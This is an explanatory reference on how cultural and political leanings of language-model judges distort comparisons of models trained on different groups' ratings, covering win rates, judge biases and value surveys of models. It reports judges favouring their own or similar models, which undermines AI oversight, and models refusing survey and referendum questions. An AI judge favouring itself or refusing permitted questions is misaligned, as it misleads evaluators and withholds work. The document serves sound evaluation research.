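# Cultural and political leanings of language-model judges in comparisons of models trained on different people's ratings

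## How a language model comes to judge models trained by different people

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks the answers of other models. Developers use judges to fill leaderboards, select training data and check whether a change in training improved a chatbot. Some researchers train several copies of one model on the ratings of different people (women and men, say, or liberals and conservatives) and use a judge to assess how the copies differ. Most judges were themselves trained on people's ratings, and a judge may have a leaning, which is a systematic tendency to score answers that express certain values higher than equally good answers that express others. A judge with a leaning could score one copy higher simply because that copy's raters hold the values the judge favours.

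### Training a model on people's ratings

After its first training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplies the right name, then continues with executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

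Part of that further training is preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked the answers. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a number that is meant to be higher for answers the raters preferred. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, on prompts that no human had labelled, to adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3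 with 175 billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later introduced DPO, a training loss that works directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning.

Neither method measures what people in general want. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. This matters because raters often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Raters who saw the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. Ratings also differed by group, with men rating the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

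Pooling such ratings into one reward model averages them, and the average is closest to the views of the largest group. So researchers train a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings to see what each group would teach it. Ali and colleagues drew an equal number of ratings from each group they compared and trained the copies with DPO. When the starting model, the method and the amount of data are the same, a difference between the copies should come from the raters.

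A model can learn from ratings only the differences that the rated answers contain. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), training failed to move models toward chosen cultural values when the candidate answers came from ordinary repeated sampling, but succeeded when the researchers used a sampling method that produced more varied answers. Models trained on two groups' ratings may therefore be nearly identical because both groups rated nearly identical answers.

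### From verdicts to a win rate

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms of automated judging: pointwise, in which the judge scores one answer; pairwise, in which it chooses between two; and listwise, in which it ranks several. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and drift more when the judge model changes.

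A chat model can judge in any of these forms because it follows written instructions. A reward model works only pointwise, scoring each answer by itself, and *JudgeBench* (2024) counts the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. The reward model takes no instructions about what to look for and scores answers by whatever its own raters rewarded.

Researchers usually turn the verdicts into a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 prompts, and the judge prefers A on 55, prefers B on 35 and declares 10 ties. With a tie counted as half a win, A's win rate is 60%. (Leaving the ties out gives 55 of 90, or 61%, so a careful study says which it did.)

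With more than two models, a win rate depends on who the opponents were. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving every model one score, chosen so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the two models' scores. A 60% win rate for A over B means odds of 1.5 to 1, and the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. If B beats a third model, C, in 75% of comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is 1.10. A's score is then 1.50 above C's, and the formula predicts that A will win 82% of their comparisons, even though the two were never compared directly. Lambert explains that reward models are trained using the same formula, with the gap between two answers' rewards in place of the gap between two models' scores.

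The arithmetic is correct, but it only summarises one judge's choices. A different judge reading the same answers would produce different odds, and so a different score for A.

### Why judges replaced human panels

The first argument for using language models as judges was practical. Zheng and colleagues described human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly", and the difference in cost has since grown. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about a tenth of a cent per evaluation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, and about one and a half cents with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.

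A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues also did much to make the use of language models as judges respectable, by showing that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on which answers were better. When GPT-4 compared answers in pairs, it agreed with the human voters in 85% of cases where neither side called a tie, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

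The judge's agreement with human voters is weaker evidence for comparisons between rater groups than it looks. The 58 voters were mostly graduate students. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% when one model was much better. Copies of one model that differ only in whose ratings they were trained on are likely to be closely matched, so agreement on them would probably be near the low end of that range.

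The larger problem is that averaging can hide low agreement with a minority group. If nine voters in ten belong to one group and the tenth to another, a judge that agrees with the majority group 90% of the time and with the minority 40% of the time has an overall agreement rate of 85%.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, show the same thing in an average rating. Four men and four women rated how offensive an online comment was on a five-point scale. Two men chose the second-lowest point and two chose the middle. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. On a scale from 0 to 1 both groups average 0.375, so a judge that gives 0.375 matches both averages without reproducing either group's opinions.

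How much groups differ depends on what one asks them. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choosing. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54. Politics mattered less than age here, but most people do not discuss politics with a chatbot, and prompts about contested values could easily make politics matter more than age.

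### Three meanings of a neutral judge

Someone who calls a judge neutral may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

A judge is value-invariant if its score does not change when only the values expressed in an answer change. The natural test is a pair of answers that differ only in those values. Soumik built similar pairs for other features, such as the same content with and without formatting marks, where an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 is even-handed and 1 means the judge always picks the same side. Four of five judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76 in favour of formatting. The same design could test for a leaning if the paired answers differed in values instead of formatting.

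Another meaning is that the judge's verdicts match those of a named population. The population must be named because no judge can match two populations that disagree. When the prompt doesn't specify a population, the judge's verdicts still match some groups better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues gave 23 models no demographic information and found that the models' ratings best matched those of white, college-educated annotators. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that, on questions of what counts as reasonable conduct, models answer more like older, white, male and more educated respondents than like respondents outside each of these groups.

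The last is that the judge faithfully applies a stated criterion (the written standard it has been told to use) and nothing else. A written standard does not guarantee this. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges that checked answers against written rubrics still favoured their own answers.

The three differ on a contested prompt. Suppose a thirty-year-old writes that her parents oppose the man she wants to marry, and asks what to do. Answer A tells her that the decision is hers, and that she should explain it calmly, refuse to keep arguing about it, and stay open to reconciliation. Answer B tells her to wait, ask an aunt her parents trust to speak for her, and seek their blessing before setting a date. Suppose also that both answers are kind, clear and equally long.

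Suppose 80% of people in a town prefer answer B to answer A. A judge that scores both answers eight out of ten is value-invariant but doesn't match the town's preferences. A judge that chooses B in 80 of 100 such cases does match them, but it is not value-invariant and would misrepresent any city where most people prefer A.

The judge can also be given a criterion. If it is told to reward support for the user's independence, a faithful judge picks A every time. It matches the town badly and is not value-invariant, but it has followed its instruction, because the criterion itself favors one side. If it is told to reward emotional awareness, the criterion doesn't obviously favor either side, and a judge that still picks A because it equates firm boundaries with emotional maturity is reading its own values into the criterion. This failure is hard to catch because the judge's explanation will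 cite emotional awareness and will sound reasonable to anyone who also equates the two.

A difficulty with value-invariance is that it assumes the values in an answer can change while its quality stays the same. Someone who thinks a marriage needs the parents' blessing may well consider answer A bad advice, and would not accept that it is equally good advice with different values. To settle whether the answers are equally good, researchers have to ask people, so they must again choose which people to ask.

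### WEIRD values, and biases that are not leanings

Discussions of cultural leanings use the label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) for the populations over-represented in psychology and in the data that models learn from. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) argues that WEIRD values are also over-represented in language-model research and evaluation. The label describes culture and doesn't distinguish left from right. An American liberal and an American conservative are both WEIRD by most measures, and Ali and colleagues concede that both countries in their study are too. Evidence that a judge prefers Western answers to Chinese ones is therefore not evidence that it prefers liberal answers to conservative ones.

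Judges also have biases that have nothing to do with values.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, usually first. Estimates of its size conflict. Soumik found it negligible in five judges, at most 0.04 on the scale described above. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of open-weight judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The two studies used different judges and different tests. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and allowed a tie, which probably makes an order effect easy to avoid. Researchers can cancel most of the bias by running every comparison in both orders.

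Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers, or occasionally shorter ones, regardless of their content. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 clearly favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them. Length bias can be mistaken for a cultural or political leaning. If one group of raters likes long answers, the model trained on its ratings will write long answers, and a judge that rewards length will appear to side with that group.

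Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. Awuni and colleagues measured the preference for related models by keeping the answering family fixed and changing the judge. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Studies disagree on whether hiding the author's identity helps. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared under blind evaluation on a task designed to exclude differences in writing style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the names removed only about 8% of self-preference in judgments of medical answers, where style remained visible.

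When a language model judges models trained on different groups' ratings, self-preference is probably a smaller problem than cultural or political leanings. The models being compared usually start as copies of the same model, so a judge related to one is related to all of them, and much of the self-preference cancels out. The judge's leanings do not cancel out, because the models differ in the values their raters taught them.

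## How a judge's leaning changes which model wins

A short formula shows why a judge's leaning can survive averaging over thousands of prompts. The formula is this reference's own simplification, and the numbers put into it below are illustrations, not measurements. For one prompt, answered by models A and B:

log-odds that the judge prefers A's answer = q + λ × d

Here q is how much better A's answer is than B's, d is how much more strongly A's answer expresses some value, such as independence from one's family, and λ is the judge's leaning toward that value. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with quality as the score. If λ is positive, A's chance of winning rises on every prompt where its answer expresses the value more strongly than B's.

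A leaning does little harm when d is negative as often as it is positive. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the leaning adds 0.4 to A's log-odds on half the prompts and subtracts 0.4 on the other half. A's win rate is then exactly 50%, as it should be. A comparison of two chatbots from unrelated developers might come close to this pattern.

Training models on different groups' ratings deliberately breaks the pattern. If A's raters valued independence and B's raters valued the family's consent, d will be positive on most prompts about families. Its average is then no longer zero, and adding prompts only gives a more precise estimate of a number that includes the judge's leaning.

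Published models of judge bias treat the bias as an added term in the comparison. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for position and a term for the judge's affinity with each model to the difference in ability. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a model of cultural or political leaning. Its extra term is a bias coefficient multiplied by the difference between two answers in some observable feature. The feature it studies is elaboration, meaning authoritative-sounding clauses that add no content, but the same formula describes a judge's leaning if the feature is the values an answer expresses.

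### A worked example

Suppose models A and B are equally good and half of the prompts touch on the contested value. If the judge's leaning adds 0.4 to the log-odds that A wins on those prompts and has no effect on the rest, A wins 59.9% of the contested comparisons and 50% of the others, or 54.9% overall. With 3,000 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A's win rate is then more than five standard errors above 50%, so anyone using an ordinary significance test would conclude that A is the better model.

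If B is better by 0.2 log-odds on every prompt, an unbiased judge would prefer B 55% of the time. A judge with the same leaning would prefer B exactly 50% of the time.

| | A's win rate, contested prompts | A's win rate, other prompts | A's overall win rate | A's overall win rate without the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | 59.9% | 50.0% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| B better by 0.2 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

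A judge's leaning can make one model win when the two are equally good, or hide a real difference between them. A researcher who sees a 50% win rate may conclude that the choice of raters made no difference, even though B's raters produced the better model.

An easy way to check for a leaning is to report results for contested and uncontested prompts separately. In the bottom row of the table, the two sets have different winners, which the overall figure doesn't show. But this difference doesn't prove that the judge has a leaning, because A's raters may have taught A to give better answers on the subjects they cared about.

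A bias of 0.4 is close to one estimated for a real judge. Katoch and colleagues fitted their model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, the set of two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues used, and estimated GPT-4's affinity for models from its own provider at 0.411. With that affinity, GPT-4 would choose the related model's answer about 60% of the time when two answers were equally good. The estimate measures self-preference rather than a leaning in values, and it has no confidence interval, so it shows only that a judge bias of this size would not be extraordinary.

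### Rewarding a direction or rewarding closeness

The formula assumes that a judge always rates answers higher when they show more of the value it favours. A judge might instead rate answers higher when they are closer to its own position, which can change which model wins.

If answers lie on a line from −1 (always defer to the family) to +1 (always decide for oneself), model A might sit at 0.4, model B at −0.4 and the judge at 0.3. In this example, one unit on the line is worth 0.5 log-odds. A directional judge's preference depends only on the gap between the models, which is 0.8, so A's advantage is 0.4 log-odds. A closeness judge's preference depends on how far each model is from the judge. A is 0.1 away and B is 0.7 away, a difference of 0.6, so A's advantage is 0.3 log-odds.

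Both judges favour A, so a researcher with only these two models could not tell the judges apart. Suppose we replace B with a model at 1.0, trained on ratings from people who prize independence above everything. The directional judge now prefers the new model to A by 0.3 log-odds, but the closeness judge prefers A by the same amount because the new model is 0.7 away from that judge.

A directional judge's leaning gives neither model an advantage only when both express the value equally. With a closeness judge, this happens whenever both models are equally far from the judge's own position, even on opposite sides. A closeness judge at 0 would treat A and B alike, and one at 0.3 would treat models at 0.1 and 0.5 alike. A closeness judge can therefore pass a test for bias with one pair of models and fail it with another.

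Political scientists draw this contrast when they study voters. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) sets out the proximity model, in which a voter's utility falls with the distance between a policy and the voter's ideal point, apart from a random component. In the rival directional model, voters want a party that firmly takes their side. *How Many Freemasons Are There?* (2020) describes the dispute between the two models as vigorous and notes that some theorists combine them.

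*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that could arise because capable judges resemble capable models, but an effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study measured similarity in how models answer, not in what they value, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that judges also favor models whose values are close to their own.

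If a judge rewards closeness to its own views, the winning raters are those whose views most resemble the judge's, but if it rewards a direction, the winners are those furthest in that direction, who may be far more extreme than the judge. To test which explanation holds, a researcher could train several copies of a model on mixtures of two groups' ratings, with, say, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% from one group. If quality stays constant, scores should rise steadily toward one end of the series when the judge rewards direction, and peak at the mixture nearest the judge's own position when it rewards closeness. A peak at either end would fit both explanations.

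### Why more verdicts do not remove the error

Collecting more comparisons makes the result more precise but does not remove the judge's bias. In the equal-quality example, 300 comparisons give a 95% confidence interval for A's win rate of roughly 49% to 61%, which includes the correct answer of 50%. With 30,000 comparisons, the interval narrows to 54.4% to 55.5% and excludes 50%, so A would wrongly appear to be better.

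Xu and colleagues prove, for a closely related model, that counting wins estimates an answer's quality plus the judge's bias toward it. A worse answer therefore outranks a better one whenever the gap in bias exceeds the gap in quality, and more comparisons don't correct this. In their test, each judge compared 30 answers to factual questions to find the best five, where quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. When the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, counting wins recovered only half of the best five, even with a verdict on every pair in both orders. Adding a term for elaboration to the analysis raised the share to 82%.

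Stronger judges did much better on that test. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, plain counting found all five, though Opus judged only one set of answers. Leanings in values may not fade in the same way. A more capable judge is better at noticing false statements in an elaborate answer, but two sound answers can differ over how much a daughter owes her parents without either containing a false statement.

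Asking the same judge to rank the same answers repeatedly averages out the randomness in its verdicts but does not change q + λd. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, found that two in commercial use almost always repeated their own verdicts (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but had severe position bias.

Repeating the comparisons can even make matters worse. If the judge's answers vary independently each time, asking five times and keeping the majority verdict raises the chance of preferring A on a contested prompt from 59.9% to 68.0%. A's overall win rate rises from 54.9% to 59.0%, with no change in either model. Majority voting looks attractive because it would magnify a real difference in quality in the same way. If the judge instead repeats the same answers, ten rankings of 300 prompts contain about as much information as 300 comparisons, and a researcher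 who counts them as 3,000 will report a standard error of 0.9 points when it should be 2.9.

Randomising the order of the answers corrects for a judge's preference for whichever comes first, but not for its leaning. Such a preference adds k to A's log-odds when A is first and subtracts k when B is first. Averaging the two log-odds cancels k and gives q + λd, which still includes the leaning. Xu and colleagues saw the equivalent with elaboration, where taking a majority vote over both orders identified 61% of the best answers, the same as plain counting.

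A panel of different judges provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, because its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between any two judges' errors in a panel of ten. By the standard formula for equally correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), ten such judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and at that correlation no panel, however large, would be equivalent to more than 4.8. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system was significantly better only if the analyst ignored the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

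These correlations can miss a leaning that all the judges share, because they only measure whether errors rise and fall together from one item to the next. If every judge in a panel leaned towards A by the same small amount on every prompt, their errors could be entirely uncorrelated and the panel would still favour A.

### What two judges reveal

Suppose two judges compare A and B on the same contested prompts. One prefers A by 0.3 log-odds and the other prefers B by 0.1. The true difference in quality is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one result from the other, and the remaining 0.4 is the difference between the effects of their leanings. At least one judge must therefore have a leaning, but we cannot tell from the verdicts which one, because each row below fits them exactly.

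| True quality difference (positive favours A) | Effect of the first judge's leaning | Effect of the second judge's leaning |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Averaging the judges' log-odds gives A an advantage of 0.1, which is correct only in the row where the leanings are equal and opposite. In the last row, both judges lean toward A, so the average favors A even though B is better. If the two judges had agreed exactly, the researcher would know only that their leanings had equal effects, not that the effects were zero. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) similarly argues that models may agree because each reasoned to the answer or because they inherited the same habits from training, and that agreement alone does not show which.

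Verdicts from a single judge are even less informative. Xu and colleagues show that moving any amount from an answer's bias to its quality leaves the predicted probability of every verdict unchanged. They increased the number of comparisons 26-fold to test whether too little data was the cause, but across 48 sets of answers, the verdicts still gave no information about how to divide the total between bias and quality.

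Statistical software can still produce a "debiased" score because the analyst has added an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the suspect feature. That is often reasonable for elaboration. For rater groups, it means assuming that the values a model learned from a group have no bearing on how good the model is, which is a large part of what the researcher set out to learn. The same problem casts doubt on Katoch and colleagues' figure of 0.411. If GPT-4 was the only judge, each model either belongs to its provider's family or doesn't, and the data could not have separated affinity from ability without the statistical penalty they used.

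Some methods for combining judges don't account for leanings. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a parameter for how well it distinguishes better models from worse ones, and proves that the models' scores can then be recovered, up to a constant added to all of them. It assumes that judges differ in how reliably they detect a difference between two models, but that none tends to prefer the worse one. A leaning shared by the judges would therefore bias the scores. To recover a ranking, *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) has to make a similar assumption, that the judge makes the same kinds of error on every model. A judge with a leaning violates this assumption because its errors depend on whose ratings the model was trained on.

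Separating quality from leaning requires information beyond the verdicts. One source is the matched pairs of a value-invariance test, where q is zero and the verdict reflects only the leaning. Another is a reference set of human ratings. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who built the reference set share the judges' biases, the correction will be wrong and nothing will reveal the error. This is a real risk when comparing rater groups, because the reference set's raters may resemble one of the groups.

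### When more than one answer is reasonable

On many contested prompts, q may not be a definite number, known or unknown, although it has been treated as one so far. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a single rater could consider several ratings correct. They trace it to missing context, including cultural context, and to incomplete definitions of the property being rated. In ordinary disagreement, by contrast, each rater has one answer in mind and the answers conflict.

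Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a forced choice, where the instructions demand one option, from a response set, which is every option the rater finds reasonable. In a forced choice, a rater who finds both options reasonable must drop one, and the record doesn't show that this happened. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover response sets from forced choices only if the task tells raters what to do when several options seem right, for example by offering a "maybe" or a tie with instructions on when to use it.

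A judge's leaning can decide which model wins by breaking ties, even if the judge never picks an answer it rates as worse. Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers from models A and B. Both rate A's answer as better in 30 pairs and B's as better in 30, and both find that either answer could reasonably win in the other 40. In those 40, A's answer stresses independence and B's stresses family consent. If the judges must choose a winner, one that always favours independence in those pairs gives A a win rate of 70%, while one that always favours family consent gives A 30%. If ties are allowed and count as half a win, both judges give A 50%.

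Guerdan and colleagues found that judges break ties differently. Across 11 rating tasks, they asked commercial language models both for a single forced choice and for a response set of all reasonable options. On a task about the fluency of summaries, judges that had chosen a negative rating also considered the positive one reasonable between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the judge. In a test on toxic comments, the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices was 30% worse at reproducing their decisions than the judge that did best on response sets. The latter had ranked seventh of eight on forced choices. The human response sets were partly hypothetical, because the original raters had given only forced choices and the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what else they would have accepted.

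A tie option helps only if the judge recognises the tie. A judge with a strong leaning may rate the answer about family consent as unreasonable, and will then choose A even when a tie is allowed.

### Where the argument fails

Many prompts, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula, have no value content, so d is zero and the judge's leaning has no effect. If only a tenth of the prompts are contested, a leaning that adds 0.4 log-odds in A's favor on those prompts raises A's overall win rate from 50% to about 51%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with 3,000 comparisons. A comparison on everyday prompts could therefore have very little of this error even if the judge leans heavily.

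The models may also not differ in values, because the two groups rated nearly identical answers or agreed about most of them. Then d is close to zero on every prompt, and the judge's leaning has almost no effect on which model wins.

Using a single λ is also a simplification. A judge might favour independence in questions about marriage and deference in questions about religion. Even if A's answers always stress independence, these leanings could offset each other over a mixed set of prompts, so that the overall win rate is fair although the win rate on each topic is not. The effect of a leaning may also not simply add to the effect of quality. A judge might ignore values when one answer is plainly better and consider them only in close cases, and the formula would then overstate the error for models of unequal quality.

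Finally, the criterion may itself favour the value, as when the judge is instructed to reward support for the user's independence. Then λd is part of quality, and removing it would make the measurement less accurate. Xu and colleagues observed the same thing with length. People tended to prefer the longer summaries in one collection of machine-written summaries, and correcting for length there reduced the share of the best summaries their method found from 52% to 43%. A win for A under such a criterion is valid, but it gives people who reject the value no reason to think A is the better model.

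## Surveys of the values held by models that serve as judges

The simplest way to look for a judge's leaning is to ask the model for its views. Researchers give it a questionnaire written for people and compare its answers with those of countries or political parties. This measures the position the model takes when asked, not how it scores other models' answers.

### The cultural map

Many cultural studies of language models use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its measures to place countries on a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that factor analysis turns each respondent's ten answers into two scores, and that a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents'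 scores.

The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the answers that mark the survival end: putting security first, being not very happy, calling homosexuality never justifiable, declining to sign petitions, and being wary of other people. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. It covers God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence. That last item is the closest to the earlier example of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage. Distance on the map represents difference in values, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the map is not a ranking.

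Early studies placed language models close to Western populations. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that models performed psychological tasks most like people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and that the resemblance fell with cultural distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and attributed this to the training data.

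Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated that study with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, using 88 countries to draw the map. They asked the ten questions in English, in three tones and with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. In the neutral tone, the other ten were all in the self-expression half. Their average position, with self-expression first, was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 units from the 2024 study's reference point for GPT models, (3.35, 0.50).

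The models differ widely, which their average does not show. Their individual distances from the reference point, calculated from the published coordinates, average 2.1 units. Self-expression scores range from 0.88 for Google's small Gemma2 2B to 6.05 for GPT-4o mini. On the traditional-secular axis, six models are in the secular half and four in the traditional half. Seven of the ten models have 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the average describes small models better than the large commercial ones that often serve as judges.

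Developing a model for a non-Western public did not reliably shift its measured values. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on self-expression. AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride and so has no valid position. When the researchers substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, AceGPT's position was near (0.5, 1.5), close to East Asian and Eastern European countries and far from any Arab one. They offer this position only as an illustration, because it depends on the substituted answer.

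Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western tilt may come more from the survey than from the training data. Their study cannot settle this, because they used one questionnaire in one language and AceGPT might answer differently in Arabic.

### Are Western answers sometimes the right ones?

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, argue that the tilt is partly a merit, whereas the word "bias" implies a fault. They put World Values Survey questions to five models and found that the answers were generally closer to those of WEIRD countries. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of Tajikistanis.

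Three language models then checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the models classified it as one. BLOOM, a multilingual model and the least WEIRD of the five, had the most violations under the Universal Declaration. One of its answers, for example, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

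| Share of answers judged to violate the charter | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (South-East Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |

These figures give the argument little support. GPT-4 has the fewest violations throughout, but that may be due more to its safety training than to Western values. GPT-3.5, which Zhou and colleagues call the most WEIRD, is only 0.1 points below Qwen under the Universal Declaration, and it has more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. Some of the answers counted as violations are claims about what happens, not endorsements of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM each received a violation for answering that election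 officials or others "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running.

The three assessors were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, and each also assessed its own answers, so this defence of the models' values relies on language-model judges. Their assessments matched the final human labels on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, and the errors were mostly on answers that the human annotators had disagreed about.

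A researcher can openly defend, on moral grounds and without the figures, a judge that marks down an answer excusing wife-beating. In the earlier formula, that value then belongs to quality. But this defense covers only some of the values on the map. No charter obliges people to sign petitions or trust strangers, and a right to choose one's husband does not settle whether to seek one's parents' blessing first.

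### Political questionnaires and real referenda

Political questionnaires also put most models on the same side, left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council. The analysis used 67 of the questions, because eight about budgets did not fit it. All 66 models fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Neither the developer's country nor whether the model's weights were open predicted a model's position within that region.

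For each of eight leading models, Barmettler also correlated the left-to-right position of the six main parties with the model's agreement with them. The correlation averaged −0.77, so the models tended to agree less with parties further to the right. The lean was moderate, though, since the 66 models as a group were closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre.

Barmettler then put 48 federal referenda from 2021 to 2026 to nine leading models. In the main test, each model read the summary from the government's official booklet in German and answered yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time. The pattern did not hold for the other eight models, as the same correlation, now with the parties' voting recommendations, averaged +0.34 and was not significant for any of them. Five of the eight agreed most with the Centre party. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether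 it sided with the left or the right in the referenda (a correlation of −0.25), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Barmettler prefers the explanation that models reject concrete proposals more readily than abstract ones, and that left-wing parties more often back change. The results for Grok and Mistral fit this well. Grok said yes to 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

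The models may instead have followed the government, whose summary they were reading. DeepSeek's model agreed with the government's recommendation on 89.1% of votes and with the Centre's on 88.4%, so its answers could reflect either deference to the government or centrism. The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote 97.9% of the time. Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift between parties, but it could if the results usually match the Centre's recommendations, as one might expect for a party in the middle. As evidence against memory, Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the popular vote on referenda held after a model's release. But few such votes were available, and the two models with figures for both periods agreed less often on the later votes. Cohere's Command A fell from 80% to 75% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick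 from 75% to 62.5%, each on eight later votes.

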